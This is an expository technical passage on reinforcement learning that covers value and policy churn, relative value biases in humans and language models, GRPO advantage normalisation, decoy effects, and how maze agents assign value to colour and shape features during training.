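Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, explain how one unintended change can lead to others. They define value churn as the change in the network's estimates for states and actions outside the batch it has just trained on. For a small update, the change at a state s̄ and action ā is approximately

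α · k(s̄, ā, s, a) · δ(s, a)

Here δ is the prediction error for the state and action in the batch, α is the learning rate, and k measures how much the two estimates depend on the same weights. In the earlier example of the red cross, k is 1 for the blue cross because the two objects share one weight.

In an actor-critic agent, such changes can form a cycle:

1. An update to the critic also changes its estimates in states outside the batch.
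2. The actor learns from these altered estimates, and its own update changes its actions in further states.
3. The critic uses the actor's new actions to calculate its next learning targets, so its next update is biased too.

A Q-learning agent has no separate actor, so changes in its value estimates can flip its greedy actions directly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, limits how much each update changes the policy, but it enforces the limit only on states in the current batch.

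Tang and Berseth's remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch at each update and penalises differences between the current and previous networks' outputs on that batch. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, CHAIN clearly reduced both value churn and the share of greedy actions that changed. With CHAIN, DoubleDQN also scored higher across the simplified Atari games.

In simulated robot control, penalising changes in the policy improved PPO in most tasks. It also often helped two actor-critic agents, but penalising changes in their value estimates helped only slightly. The gains were large for big networks. With layers four times as wide, the policy penalty raised PPO's average return from 3,014 to 4,917 for a four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 for a humanoid, over six runs each.

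These returns do not show whether steadier choices caused the improvement. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), reports that the penalty also adjusts the size of the learning steps, which could help by itself. Tang and colleagues trained agents on sequences of tasks and found that churn grew as the agents lost their ability to learn new tasks. They attribute this to updates for different states becoming more alike, so that training on one state disturbs more of the others. Churn can therefore get worse with longer training. A version of CHAIN for task sequences outperformed related methods in most of 24 environments.

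*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) links value churn to a lasting bad habit. In a four-room maze, the best route went through the bottom room. A PPO agent overestimated some values there and learned to avoid the room instead of correcting them. Its policy in that part of the maze was still weak at the end of training. A modified agent, which evaluated a fixed policy for longer before replacing it, overestimated less and found the best route. As in the hot stove effect, the first agent avoided the experience that could have corrected its estimates. However, this evidence comes from only one small maze.

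### Whether churn is harmful

Churn can also be useful, because an agent whose greedy action keeps changing tries different actions without any deliberate randomness. Schaul and colleagues tested this by removing DoubleDQN's random actions after the first 2% of training, and the agent still performed well in many games. To reduce churn in behaviour, they also had the agent act with the older copy of its network, which changes only every 7,500 updates. This sometimes lowered scores even when the agent kept its random actions. When they made both changes, performance collapsed in most games.

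The benefit depends on the agent. Without random actions, R2D2 seemed to explore less effectively in about half of the games, despite its high churn. The researchers suspect this is partly because R2D2 makes only 40,000 updates in training, compared with DoubleDQN's ten million, and so passes through far fewer policies.

DoubleDQN kept most of the exploration benefit of churn even when it acted with a copy of its network refreshed only about every 1,000 updates, so most of its churn is unnecessary. Advantage Learning, which reduced churn, scored higher than ordinary Q-learning when neither used random actions. These results are compatible with Tang and Berseth's, because an agent can benefit from varied behaviour while it collects data and still learn better when updates disturb fewer unrelated states. Schaul and colleagues would prefer an exploration method that designers can control separately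 from learning.

### Which checkpoints and seeds to test

Repeating trials on a single checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training, does not detect churn, because a greedy agent makes the same choice in the same state every time, even if the next update would reverse it. Researchers need to repeat the test on several checkpoints from different points in training.

In the R2D2 results, the share of states where two policies had different greedy actions rose quickly with the number of updates between them, then levelled off, generally at 20% to 60%. Policies 100 updates apart usually differed little more than policies 20 updates apart. This is consistent with some states flipping back and forth while the rest stay the same. Checkpoints saved a few dozen updates apart, after the score has levelled off, should therefore reveal most of the unstable choices. Much earlier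 checkpoints also differ because of what the agent has since learned.

The final checkpoint can make preferences look more settled than they were. Developers often lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, and in an actor-critic agent trained this way, policy change fell to zero too. If a choice was flipping until then, the agent keeps whichever option it preferred last. Stability also doesn't show that training succeeded. Of three DoubleDQN runs on the game Freeway, the two that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the one that reached a high score.

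Those three runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's initial weights and random events. A few seeds may not show whether a preference is typical of the training method. If half of all runs end up preferring A and half B, three runs will all agree 25% of the time, and ten runs will all agree 0.2% of the time.

In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) trained Q-learning agents on MsPacman and Breakout, with 15 runs per method. They measured how often pairs of agents chose the same action in a fixed set of states from expert play. Rounding the Q-values to a grid increased agreement, which the researchers attribute partly to small gaps between the values of actions. For example, if two actions have estimates of 0.501 and 0.504, both become 0.50, and agents that break ties by taking the first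 action listed will all choose the same one. But agents with rounded values could agree on the wrong action, as their low scores on Breakout indicated. When the researchers combined rounding with regularisation, which constrains the network's weights, agreement stayed high and scores were similar to those of ordinary agents.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) connects disagreement between runs to the softmax temperature. If the Q-values of two runs differ by at most Δ in some state, and both runs use a temperature of at least Δ/κ, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

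This consistency makes the agent's choices less accurate. If Δ is 0.005 and κ is 0.1, the temperature is 0.05. In the corridor, an agent with correct estimates would then choose the right direction only 59% of the time at 5 steps and 50.5% at 300. Two runs would behave alike largely because both would choose almost at random.

Hussing and colleagues therefore raise the temperature only where estimates are uncertain. A single run has no access to the other runs' estimates, so their method, QED, instead uses the disagreement between two critics within the run. On 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with little or no loss of return at well-chosen settings. At the strongest settings, return fell by about 5% for one base algorithm and more than 10% for the other, and learning was slower. The runs' actions also became more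 similar, so the lower divergence did not come only from added randomness. In one task, a simulated cheetah started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop in three ordinary runs, but with a wide jump in all three QED runs.

### Indifference or inconsistency

An agent that flips between two equally good actions is indifferent between them and loses no reward by flipping. Schaul and colleagues checked for this in Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, because they could calculate the true action values. Well after the agents had learned to play perfectly, most flips happened in states where the value gap was zero, such as when the ball was still high up. Flips in states where the action mattered became steadily rarer.

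The Atari results are harder to interpret. Most switches were between actions that do different things, but different actions can have the same value. For instance, going up and then left often leads to the same place as going left and then up.

When the true values are unknown, a researcher can compare the returns of checkpoints that make different choices in the same state. The agent's own Q-values are unreliable for this, because their errors may be causing the flips. The comparison should cover whole episodes, since a mistake that lowers the return by 0.001 when made once can make the agent lose the entire reward if it keeps repeating it.

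Another test is to make one option clearly better. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 flips between two equal rewards of 1, each 50 steps away. Moving one of them to 40 steps away creates a value gap of only about 0.013, because a wrong step still adds just two moves. Errors of 0.005 in both estimates cannot reverse that gap. An agent that was merely indifferent should now choose the nearer reward at almost every checkpoint, whichever of the two the researcher moved. If it keeps flipping, or still favours the further reward, such small errors do not explain its choices. The test is fair only if the agent trained with rewards at varying distances, because otherwise the new layout is out of distribution.

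## How the other options change a choice

An agent can choose a clearly worse option because of the alternatives it saw with each option during learning. In relative value learning, the agent stores each reward relative to the other rewards in the same comparison. This makes small differences easier to learn but causes errors when the agent chooses between options from different comparisons.

Researchers look for these errors with a transfer test, in which the learner chooses for the first time between options it learned about in separate pairs. In the standard design, each option in one pair gives 10 points or nothing, and each option in another gives 1 point or nothing. In each pair, the better option gives points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The options therefore average 7.5 and 2.5 points in the first pair, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the second.

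A common account of relative learning is range normalisation, which rescales each reward R by the lowest and highest rewards in its own comparison:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

A payoff of 10 in the first pair and a payoff of 1 in the second both become 1, so the two pairs look alike:

| Option | Average payoff | Scaled by the overall range (0 to 10) | Scaled by the pair's own range |
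|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Suppose the agent uses the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2. It picks the better option in the 1-point pair only 56% of the time if it scales rewards by the overall range, and 92% of the time if it scales them by the pair's own range. But the second scaling also makes it choose the 0.75 option over the 2.5 option 92% of the time in the transfer test.

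Subtracting each pair's average reward from its payoffs, known as centring, causes the same mistake. The pairs average 5 and 0.5, so the 2.5 option gets a value of −2.5 and the 0.75 option gets +0.25. But centring leaves the gaps within the pairs at 5 and 0.5, so the 1-point pair remains harder to learn.

The agent can make this mistake even if it gives some weight to absolute payoffs. Suppose it values each option at a weighted average of the last two columns, with weight ω on the column that uses the pair's own range. The 2.5 option is worth 0.25 whatever the weight, while the 0.75 option is worth 0.075 + 0.675ω. The agent therefore prefers the 0.75 option once ω exceeds about 26%.

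Fixed values always produce a consistent ranking, even when it is wrong, so a test of transitivity would not reveal the problem. A researcher can detect it only by knowing the actual payoffs or by training two agents on the same option with different alternatives.

### Transfer tests on people

The pattern comes from research on human learning. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) asked 60 people to learn about pairs of symbols that won or lost either €1 or 10 cents. In the transfer test, people chose the better 10-cent symbol 71% of the times it appeared and the worse €1 symbol 41% of the time, although the first paid 7.5 cents on average and the second paid 25. These rates cover all pairings, but people also favored the lower-paying symbol when choosing directly between the two.

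People also chose a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time more often than one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time (56% against 42%). The first had been the better option in its pair and the second the worse. Rescaling alone can't make a loss worth more than a gain, so this result suggests people also centred the payoffs. But they learned somewhat better when €1 was at stake, which means absolute size still mattered. A mixture of absolute and relative values fitted their choices better than either alone.

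*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023) used the 10-point and 1-point design with 561 people in 11 countries. Participants learned both kinds of pair equally well, choosing the better option about 80% of the time. When they had to choose between the 0.75 option and the 2.5 option, they chose the 2.5 option only 33% of the time, and less than half the time in every country.

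Risk aversion does not explain the reversal. Participants could have avoided the 2.5 option out of caution, because it usually pays nothing. But when the researchers described the same two gambles in words and numbers, about 60% of choices went to the 2.5 option. When the 7.5 option was paired with the 0.75 option, 56% of choices went to the 7.5 option. Complete range normalisation predicts 50%, so choices still reflected a little information about absolute payoffs.

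Several formulas would produce this reversal. Under divisive normalisation, for example, a person divides each reward by the sum of all the rewards on offer. An option that pays 50 is worth 50/64, or 0.78, next to an option that pays 14. Adding a third option that pays 32 lowers the first option's value to 50/96, or 0.52. Under range normalisation, the first option is worth 1 in both cases because it pays the most.

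*The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (Bavard and Palminteri, 2023) compared the two rules in eight experiments with 500 people. People valued the best option in a group of three no less than the best option in a pair, which counts against the divisive rule. An option's position within its group's range mattered more. People were less likely to choose an option with an average reward of 50 if they had learned it alongside options averaging 14 and 86 than if it had been the best in its group. Their numerical ratings of the options showed the same pattern.

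Range normalisation did not fit perfectly either. It puts the middle option halfway between the other two, but people valued it almost as low as the worst one, and they had rarely chosen it during learning. When the researchers made the best option unavailable on many trials, people chose the middle option more and later valued it more highly. The value a learner gives an option therefore seems to depend on how often the learner has chosen it, as well as on its reward.

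This leaves room for other explanations of the transfer results. People may repeat choices they made often during learning, as *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) proposes. They may also find it rewarding in itself to pick the best option available. In one model comparison in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), this idea and range adaptation each best described about half of the participants (45% and 52%). A study described in INCIA's *Humans and Rats* (2026) found the bias in rats too.

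### Transfer tests on language models

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) gave a similar test to four language models. The prompt described eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, which paid about $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The model chose from each pair five times, and after every choice the researchers added both machines' payoffs to the prompt. The transfer test then offered all 28 possible pairs without further feedback. The researchers ran this 30 times per model.

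The models learned only from the prompt, and their weights never changed. Each choice was a separate request that included the full record of payoffs. The record did not show which machines the model had chosen, so a habit of repeating choices cannot explain the results.

Only GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B learned the original pairs well enough for further analysis. The table shows how often they chose the higher-paying machine when it had been the worse one in its own pair and its rival had been the better one:

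| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo, $3 gap | $9 gap | $15 gap | Llama-2-70B, $3 gap | $9 gap | $15 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13–17% | 57–80% | 90% | 47–53% | 57–63% | 87% |
| Rate feelings about each machine first | 20–30% | 69–70% | 100% | 57–63% | 67–87% | 100% |
| Estimate each payoff first | 80–100% | 93–97% | 100% | 80–93% | 93–100% | 97% |
| Record states each difference | 3% | 14–31% | 63% | 10–17% | 17% | 20% |
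| Record lists each payoff separately | 80–87% | 100% | 100% | 43–53% | 60–80% | 87% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4-Turbo usually chose an $18 machine over a $21 machine, but not over a $33 one. The mixture formula predicts this kind of limit. The machines' average payoffs span $21, so if random variation is ignored, a machine that won its pair ranks above a machine that lost its pair but pays d dollars more whenever the weight ω exceeds d/(d + 21). This threshold is 12.5% for a gap of $3, 30% for $9 and 42% for $15. GPT-4-Turbo's choices therefore fit a weight between 12.5% and 30%.

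The bias became much stronger when the record stated how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. Llama-2-70B then chose the $18 machine over the $33 machine in 24 of 30 runs. Asking the models to estimate the payoffs first nearly eliminated the bias. The models had all the information they needed in every condition, so the bias came from how they used it. The stronger bias is a salience effect, since the wording of the record made relative results stand out.

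In *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) extended the test to five tasks and four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They compared a neutral record of payoffs with one that stated the differences between them. The explicit comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 74.6% to 81.5%, but lowered it in the transfer test from 77.1% to 73.4%.

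The researchers measured the bias by comparing how often a model chose the option that had usually done better in its original group with how often an agent that always maximised reward would choose it. The models exceeded the reward-maximising rate in two of the five tasks with the neutral record and in four with explicit comparisons. In the slot-machine task from the first study, that rate was 62.5%, and the models reached 72.1% with the neutral record and 92.6% with explicit comparisons. In the one task where the models never exceeded it, the reward-maximising rate was 96.9%, which left almost no room to detect a bias.

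The researchers also fitted the mixture formula to the models' choices. The average weight on relative rewards was 0.13 with the neutral record and 0.26 with explicit comparisons. Choice models that included relative rewards fitted best in most cases, but not in one task with payoffs of 0 or 1 point.

These four models had all been fine-tuned, so the team also tested Gemma 7B, which had only been pretrained. It chose the relatively better option 91% of the time with explicit comparisons, far above the reward-maximising 62.5%, so a large bias does not require reinforcement learning. With the neutral record, Gemma's rate was 61%, which is no evidence of a bias. The prompt also changed the model's internal activity. The difference in relative value predicted the activity of 72% of the units in the final hidden layer with explicit comparisons, compared with 3% with the neutral record. For the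 difference in absolute value, the share fell from 19% to 2%.

A journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), again used bandit tasks. The models in these transfer results are more than two years old. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 newer models and found that earlier items in a prompt shifted their choices on a later neutral question, and that neither scale nor reasoning reliably reduced such effects. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) studied risky choices in 20 newer models and reported a contrast between reasoning and conversational models. Neither result shows whether a current model would choose the $18 machine over the $21 one.

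Comparison can also make valuations more accurate. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated gains and losses of different sizes. Their ratings rose less and less as the amounts grew when they rated each outcome alone, but became closer to proportional to the amounts when they could see other outcomes or their earlier ratings.

### Group normalisation in training

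Language models also meet relative rewards when training does change their weights. GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same prompt, gives each answer an advantage that sets the direction and size of its update:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the mean estimates the expected reward for that prompt, and that dividing by σ puts prompts with different reward ranges on the same scale. Two answers with rewards of 7.5 and 2.5 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0.75 and 0.25.

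This looks like range normalisation, but an advantage is an instruction for one update and not a value that the model keeps. Subtracting a baseline b does not even change the average direction of the updates, because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1:

Σ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · ∇ Σ π(a) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. The group mean also includes the answer's own reward, but in a group of G answers this only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G.

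Yet an agent trained this way can still fail a transfer test, even without a baseline or any normalisation. Suppose a softmax policy has one score per option, all starting at zero, and trains on the two pairs from the standard design. In each pair, the average policy-gradient update raises the better option's score and lowers the worse option's by the same amount:

π(better) · π(worse) · (difference in average reward)

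The 0.75 option therefore ends up with a positive score and the 2.5 option with a negative one, so the agent prefers the 0.75 option. This happens because training never compares options from different pairs. A language model has no separate score for each option, so its choice would depend on how its network generalises. To find out, researchers would have to train a model's weights on separate comparisons, then offer it new pairs without a record of payoffs in the prompt.

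Dividing by σ can cause a different problem when rewards are random. Suppose answer A always earns 1, while answer B earns 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by σ leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A beats B 75% of the time, so A's average advantage is +0.5 and training favours it. Without the division, A's average advantage would be −0.75.

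This distortion shrinks as groups get larger, because μ and σ approach fixed values. *SocialRL* (2026) derives this result for conversations with several turns. If each answer always earns the same reward, the best answer never has a negative advantage in a group of any size. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related bias when models predicted random outcomes. Dividing by σ pushed them towards overconfident predictions, while the version without this division was approximately unbiased.

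The division also gives groups with mostly correct or mostly wrong answers a larger share of the training signal than they would otherwise have, though still less than evenly split groups. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.6, so the average size is 0.66. In a group split four to four, every advantage has a size of 1. Without the division, the two averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but in this example that is true only of the wrong answer, not of the group's average.

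Whether removing the division helps depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, since the division magnifies tiny differences. Removing it made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026), normalising within each prompt worked best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the methods were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that a GRPO variant without the division reduces bias but makes the updates more variable.

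### When a third option carries information

In the transfer test, the agent earns less reward because the other options influence its choices. But when an agent cannot evaluate its options precisely, taking the other options into account can increase its reward, even if doing so reverses its preferences.

Suppose an agent must choose between a 60% chance of 20 points (option T) and a 40% chance of 30 points (option C). Both average 12 points. A third option, D, offers a 50% chance of 18 points. T is better than D in both probability and payoff, while C is better only in payoff. People tend to choose T more often when D is present, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Replacing D with a 35% chance of 28 points should shift choices towards C, because C is better than this decoy in both respects.

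This violates independence from irrelevant options, but the decoy, D, can be informative. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether T or C is worth more, and that the values of all three options come independently from the same distribution. Those values can be ordered in six ways. T is above D in three of them, and above C in two of those three. If the agent knows only that T is worth more than D, choosing T is right 67% of the time, compared with 50% if it ignores the decoy.

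Chen, Chang and Howes (2021), in *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, tested whether a trained agent would discover this, building on an earlier analysis by Howes and colleagues. Their deep reinforcement-learning agent chose between three gambles. Before choosing, it could calculate a gamble's expected value or compare two gambles on probability or payoff. Each step carried a small penalty, and the results contained errors. The agent received a reward of 1 for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and −1 for choosing either of the others.

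After three million training samples, an agent that could both calculate and compare earned more reward than agents that could do only one. It also showed the attraction effect, although nothing in its reward favoured T over C. The effect grew when calculations were noisier, and shrank when comparisons were noisier or the penalty for gathering information was larger. When the decoy was in a neutral position, the agent chose T and C equally often.

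The order of the agent's steps suggests how the effect arises. On random sets of gambles, it usually calculated all three expected values and then often chose. On sets with a decoy, the calculations could not separate T from C, so the agent looked for further evidence, comparing payoffs after the calculations about nine times in ten.

The experiment shows that reward maximisation can produce such reversals, but not that it produces them in people, because Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and cost settings until the agent's choices matched human data. T and C were also worth the same in the attraction tests, so the agent lost nothing by reversing its choice. The agent benefited from comparisons because it had trained on random gambles, where a worse option is evidence about a better one. A decoy that a seller adds to promote a particular product carries no such evidence, but it can still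 steer an agent with the same policy towards that product.

*Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, suggests that some agents should be able to compare options for this reason. The argument covers options presented together, with stated probabilities and payoffs that the agent can evaluate only roughly. It predicts that the reversal should weaken as the agent calculates more accurately. It does not cover the transfer test, where the agent chooses between only two options, whose payoffs it has learned from experience. It also does not explain why a choice would change with the order or labels of the options, as in *Semantic Bandits* (2026), when neither carries information about reward.

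A similar argument could still explain part of the transfer results. Suppose an agent remembers only that one option won its pair and another lost in a different pair. If all four options came independently from the same distribution, the winner is worth more than the loser five times in six, so it is a good choice. Hayes and colleagues' slot machines remove this advantage, because when a winner and a loser from different pairs meet, the loser pays more exactly half the time. The language models could also read every payoff in the prompt, so they did not need to rely on which option had won. They chose correctly once they had estimated the payoffs, which suggests that they had been using an easy comparison in place of a calculation they could do.

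## Which features acquire value in training

If an agent is rewarded only for red crosses, as in the earlier toy example, the reward does not determine whether it comes to value red, crosses or only the combination. Its choice between a red ring and a blue cross therefore depends on how learning divided the credit for the reward between colour and shape.

### How features share the credit

Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on animals. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns that cues such as a light or a tone predict food:

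ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the food, αᵢ is the cue's salience, β is a learning rate, and λ is the greatest strength that the food can support. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial. The bracketed term is a prediction error, much like the one in Q-learning, but all the cues present share it. How much an animal learns about one cue therefore depends on how well the other cues already predict the food.

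Suppose the light has a salience of 0.4, the tone has a salience of 0.1, and β and λ are both 1. On the first trial, the light gains 0.4 and the tone 0.1, which leaves an error of 0.5. On the next trial, they gain 0.2 and 0.05. Learning stops as their strengths approach 0.8 and 0.2, even though the tone predicts the food as well as the light does. Psychologists call this overshadowing. If the animal has already learned about the light alone, the light's strength is 1 and the error is zero when the tone is added, so the animal learns nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin described this effect, known as blocking, in the late 1960s.

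Neural networks show a similar effect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called it gradient starvation, after finding that a network learns a class's rarer features more slowly because the frequent ones use up most of the gradient. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how a feature that the network learns quickly can also slow the learning of others. Once that feature is enough to classify an example correctly, the example produces little further gradient, which leaves the network too weak a signal to learn the remaining features.

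In a classifier with the usual logistic loss, for instance, the training signal is proportional to 1 − σ(v), where v is the score of the correct answer. This quantity is 0.5 when v is 0 and 0.0067 when v is 5. If a feature that is learned quickly has already raised the score to 5, a slower feature receives about 1/75 of the signal it would have received at the start. Unlike the error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, this signal never reaches zero.

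*Gradient Starvation* describes a network with 500 hidden units that learned to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate. More training on the same data may therefore not teach an agent about a feature it has neglected.

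### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Brown and Young studied how agents divide credit among features in 8-by-8 mazes. The goal objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal. They left out blue goals at this stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so their results should be symmetrical. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

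A second analysis included another 190 agents whose training had distractors, which are objects that do not affect the reward, for a total of 298 agents.

For the tests, the researchers added green, a filled circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the number of objects to 24. Each of the 276 possible pairs formed one test environment. Training had not constrained the agents' choices in these tests. Even so, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Its predicted choice rates were off by about nine percentage points on average. Each agent's choices therefore came close to following a single ranking.

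Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all the objects that shared each one. Shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Agents trained on black goals mostly generalised to other objects of the same shape.

But color sometimes gained more value than shape. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The value red gained thus depended on the shape it appeared with, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule would predict.

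Agents often kept values from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, as well as for crosses. To check this across all the two-stage agents, the researchers compared agents whose training differed in a single feature of the first goal. A feature that appeared only in the first goal had a much higher final score in agents trained on it than in agents that never were.

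When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature. An agent trained on another red object before red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on red crosses. This resembles partial blocking, with red corresponding to Kamin's light. The order of the goals therefore matters, and crosses often ended up with less value if they came second. Brown and Young found no strong order effect when the goals shared no feature.

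The agents' reward during training fits this explanation. Reward often fell when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some agents it did not fall at all, because the new goal had a feature they already approached. Such an agent collects the new reward from the start, so it has little error to learn from.

Training also affected how many objects an agent pursued. Most agents ignored most objects, but agents whose training goals had included more distinct features pursued more objects.

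### A model of how values form

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one per feature. In the simplest version, a feature's value is its weight multiplied by its salience, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The agent reaches the goal instead of nothing with probability P = σ(v).

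The method then simulates training on these ten numbers. It raises P + τh(P), where h(P) is the entropy, which is highest when P is 50%, and τ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the goal's value would grow forever. Each step changes the weights in proportion to

(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

Here φ lists the goal's features and S contains the saliences. The factor 1 − τv is zero when v reaches 1/τ, so 1/τ is the target value at which training stops. The last factor divides the change between the features. As in the toy example, a feature with twice the salience gains four times as much value:

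gain of feature i = (target − current value of the goal) × sᵢ² / Σ s²

Suppose each shape has a salience of 2, each colour a salience of 1, and the target is 5. Shape then takes four-fifths of every gain and colour one-fifth. The agent trains first on red crosses and then on red rings:

| Stage | Cross | Ring | Red | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
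| After red crosses | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| After red rings | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 5 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 4 of its final value of 5, with 3.2 going to the ring shape and 0.8 to red. The agent never sees a cross in this stage, so crosses keep their value, and the increase for red also raises the value of the red cross. The red cross, the old goal, ends up worth 5.8, and the red ring, the new goal, is worth 5. If offered both, the agent would go to the red cross 69% of the time, even though it had just finished training on the red ring.

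By the same calculation, an agent trained only on red rings would value the ring shape at 4 instead of 3.2, and red at 1 instead of 1.8. If the agent trained on red rings first, the ring would be worth 4 and the cross 3.2, so the order of training decides which one it prefers. If the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, each ends up worth 5 in either order, because they share no features.

The result changes when a distractor is present during training. In the model, the goal's features gain value in proportion to the probability of not reaching the goal, while the distractor's features lose value in proportion to the probability of reaching the distractor. A feature they share gains value only in proportion to the probability of reaching neither. Suppose the red cross is present as a distractor when training on red rings begins. The agent would go to the cross 98% of the time, to the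 ring 2%, and to neither less than 1%. The ring shape would gain value about as fast as the cross shape lost it, and the value of red would hardly change. By the end of training, the agent would prefer the ring. The model therefore predicts that the old goal loses its advantage if the agent has to choose between the two goals during training.

The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters, which are the same for all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions. The loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better:

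| Version | Loss, all agents | Preferred object predicted correctly | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

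The full model predicted much better than the version that uses only the last stage, which confirms that early goals matter. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, the model could also predict the effects of a second. But ignoring the order of the stages made predictions only slightly worse, so either order effects account for little of the variation between agents or the model does not describe them well, as Brown and Young acknowledge.

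The old goal's advantage is also smaller with the fitted numbers than in the example. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a target of 1.43. With the same saliences, the old goal's advantage over the new one would be 0.23, and the agent would choose the old goal 56% of the time.

The fitted strengths, which correspond to squared salience, are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red is stronger than the diamond, which explains why the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects. When the weights start at zero, shape accounts for 87% of the value of a black cross in the model, 67% for a red cross and only 44% for a red diamond.

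Training on one shape can also change the value of another. Training on crosses lowers the value of rings. Training on solid diamonds raises the value of filled circles, which were never a goal, but has almost no effect on hollow diamonds. The network may therefore respond more to whether a shape is filled than to its outline.

Brown and Young point out that they used one learning algorithm, one type of network, one task and at most two stages. The network was convolutional, a type that earlier research had found to favour shape over colour when classifying images, so their ranking of features may not hold for other networks. They also assumed in their model that the values of colour and shape add together, and they trained each agent with only one random seed.

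### Different seeds, different features

The random seed can determine which feature an agent values. In a second maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape, which is the opposite of what Brown and Young generally found.

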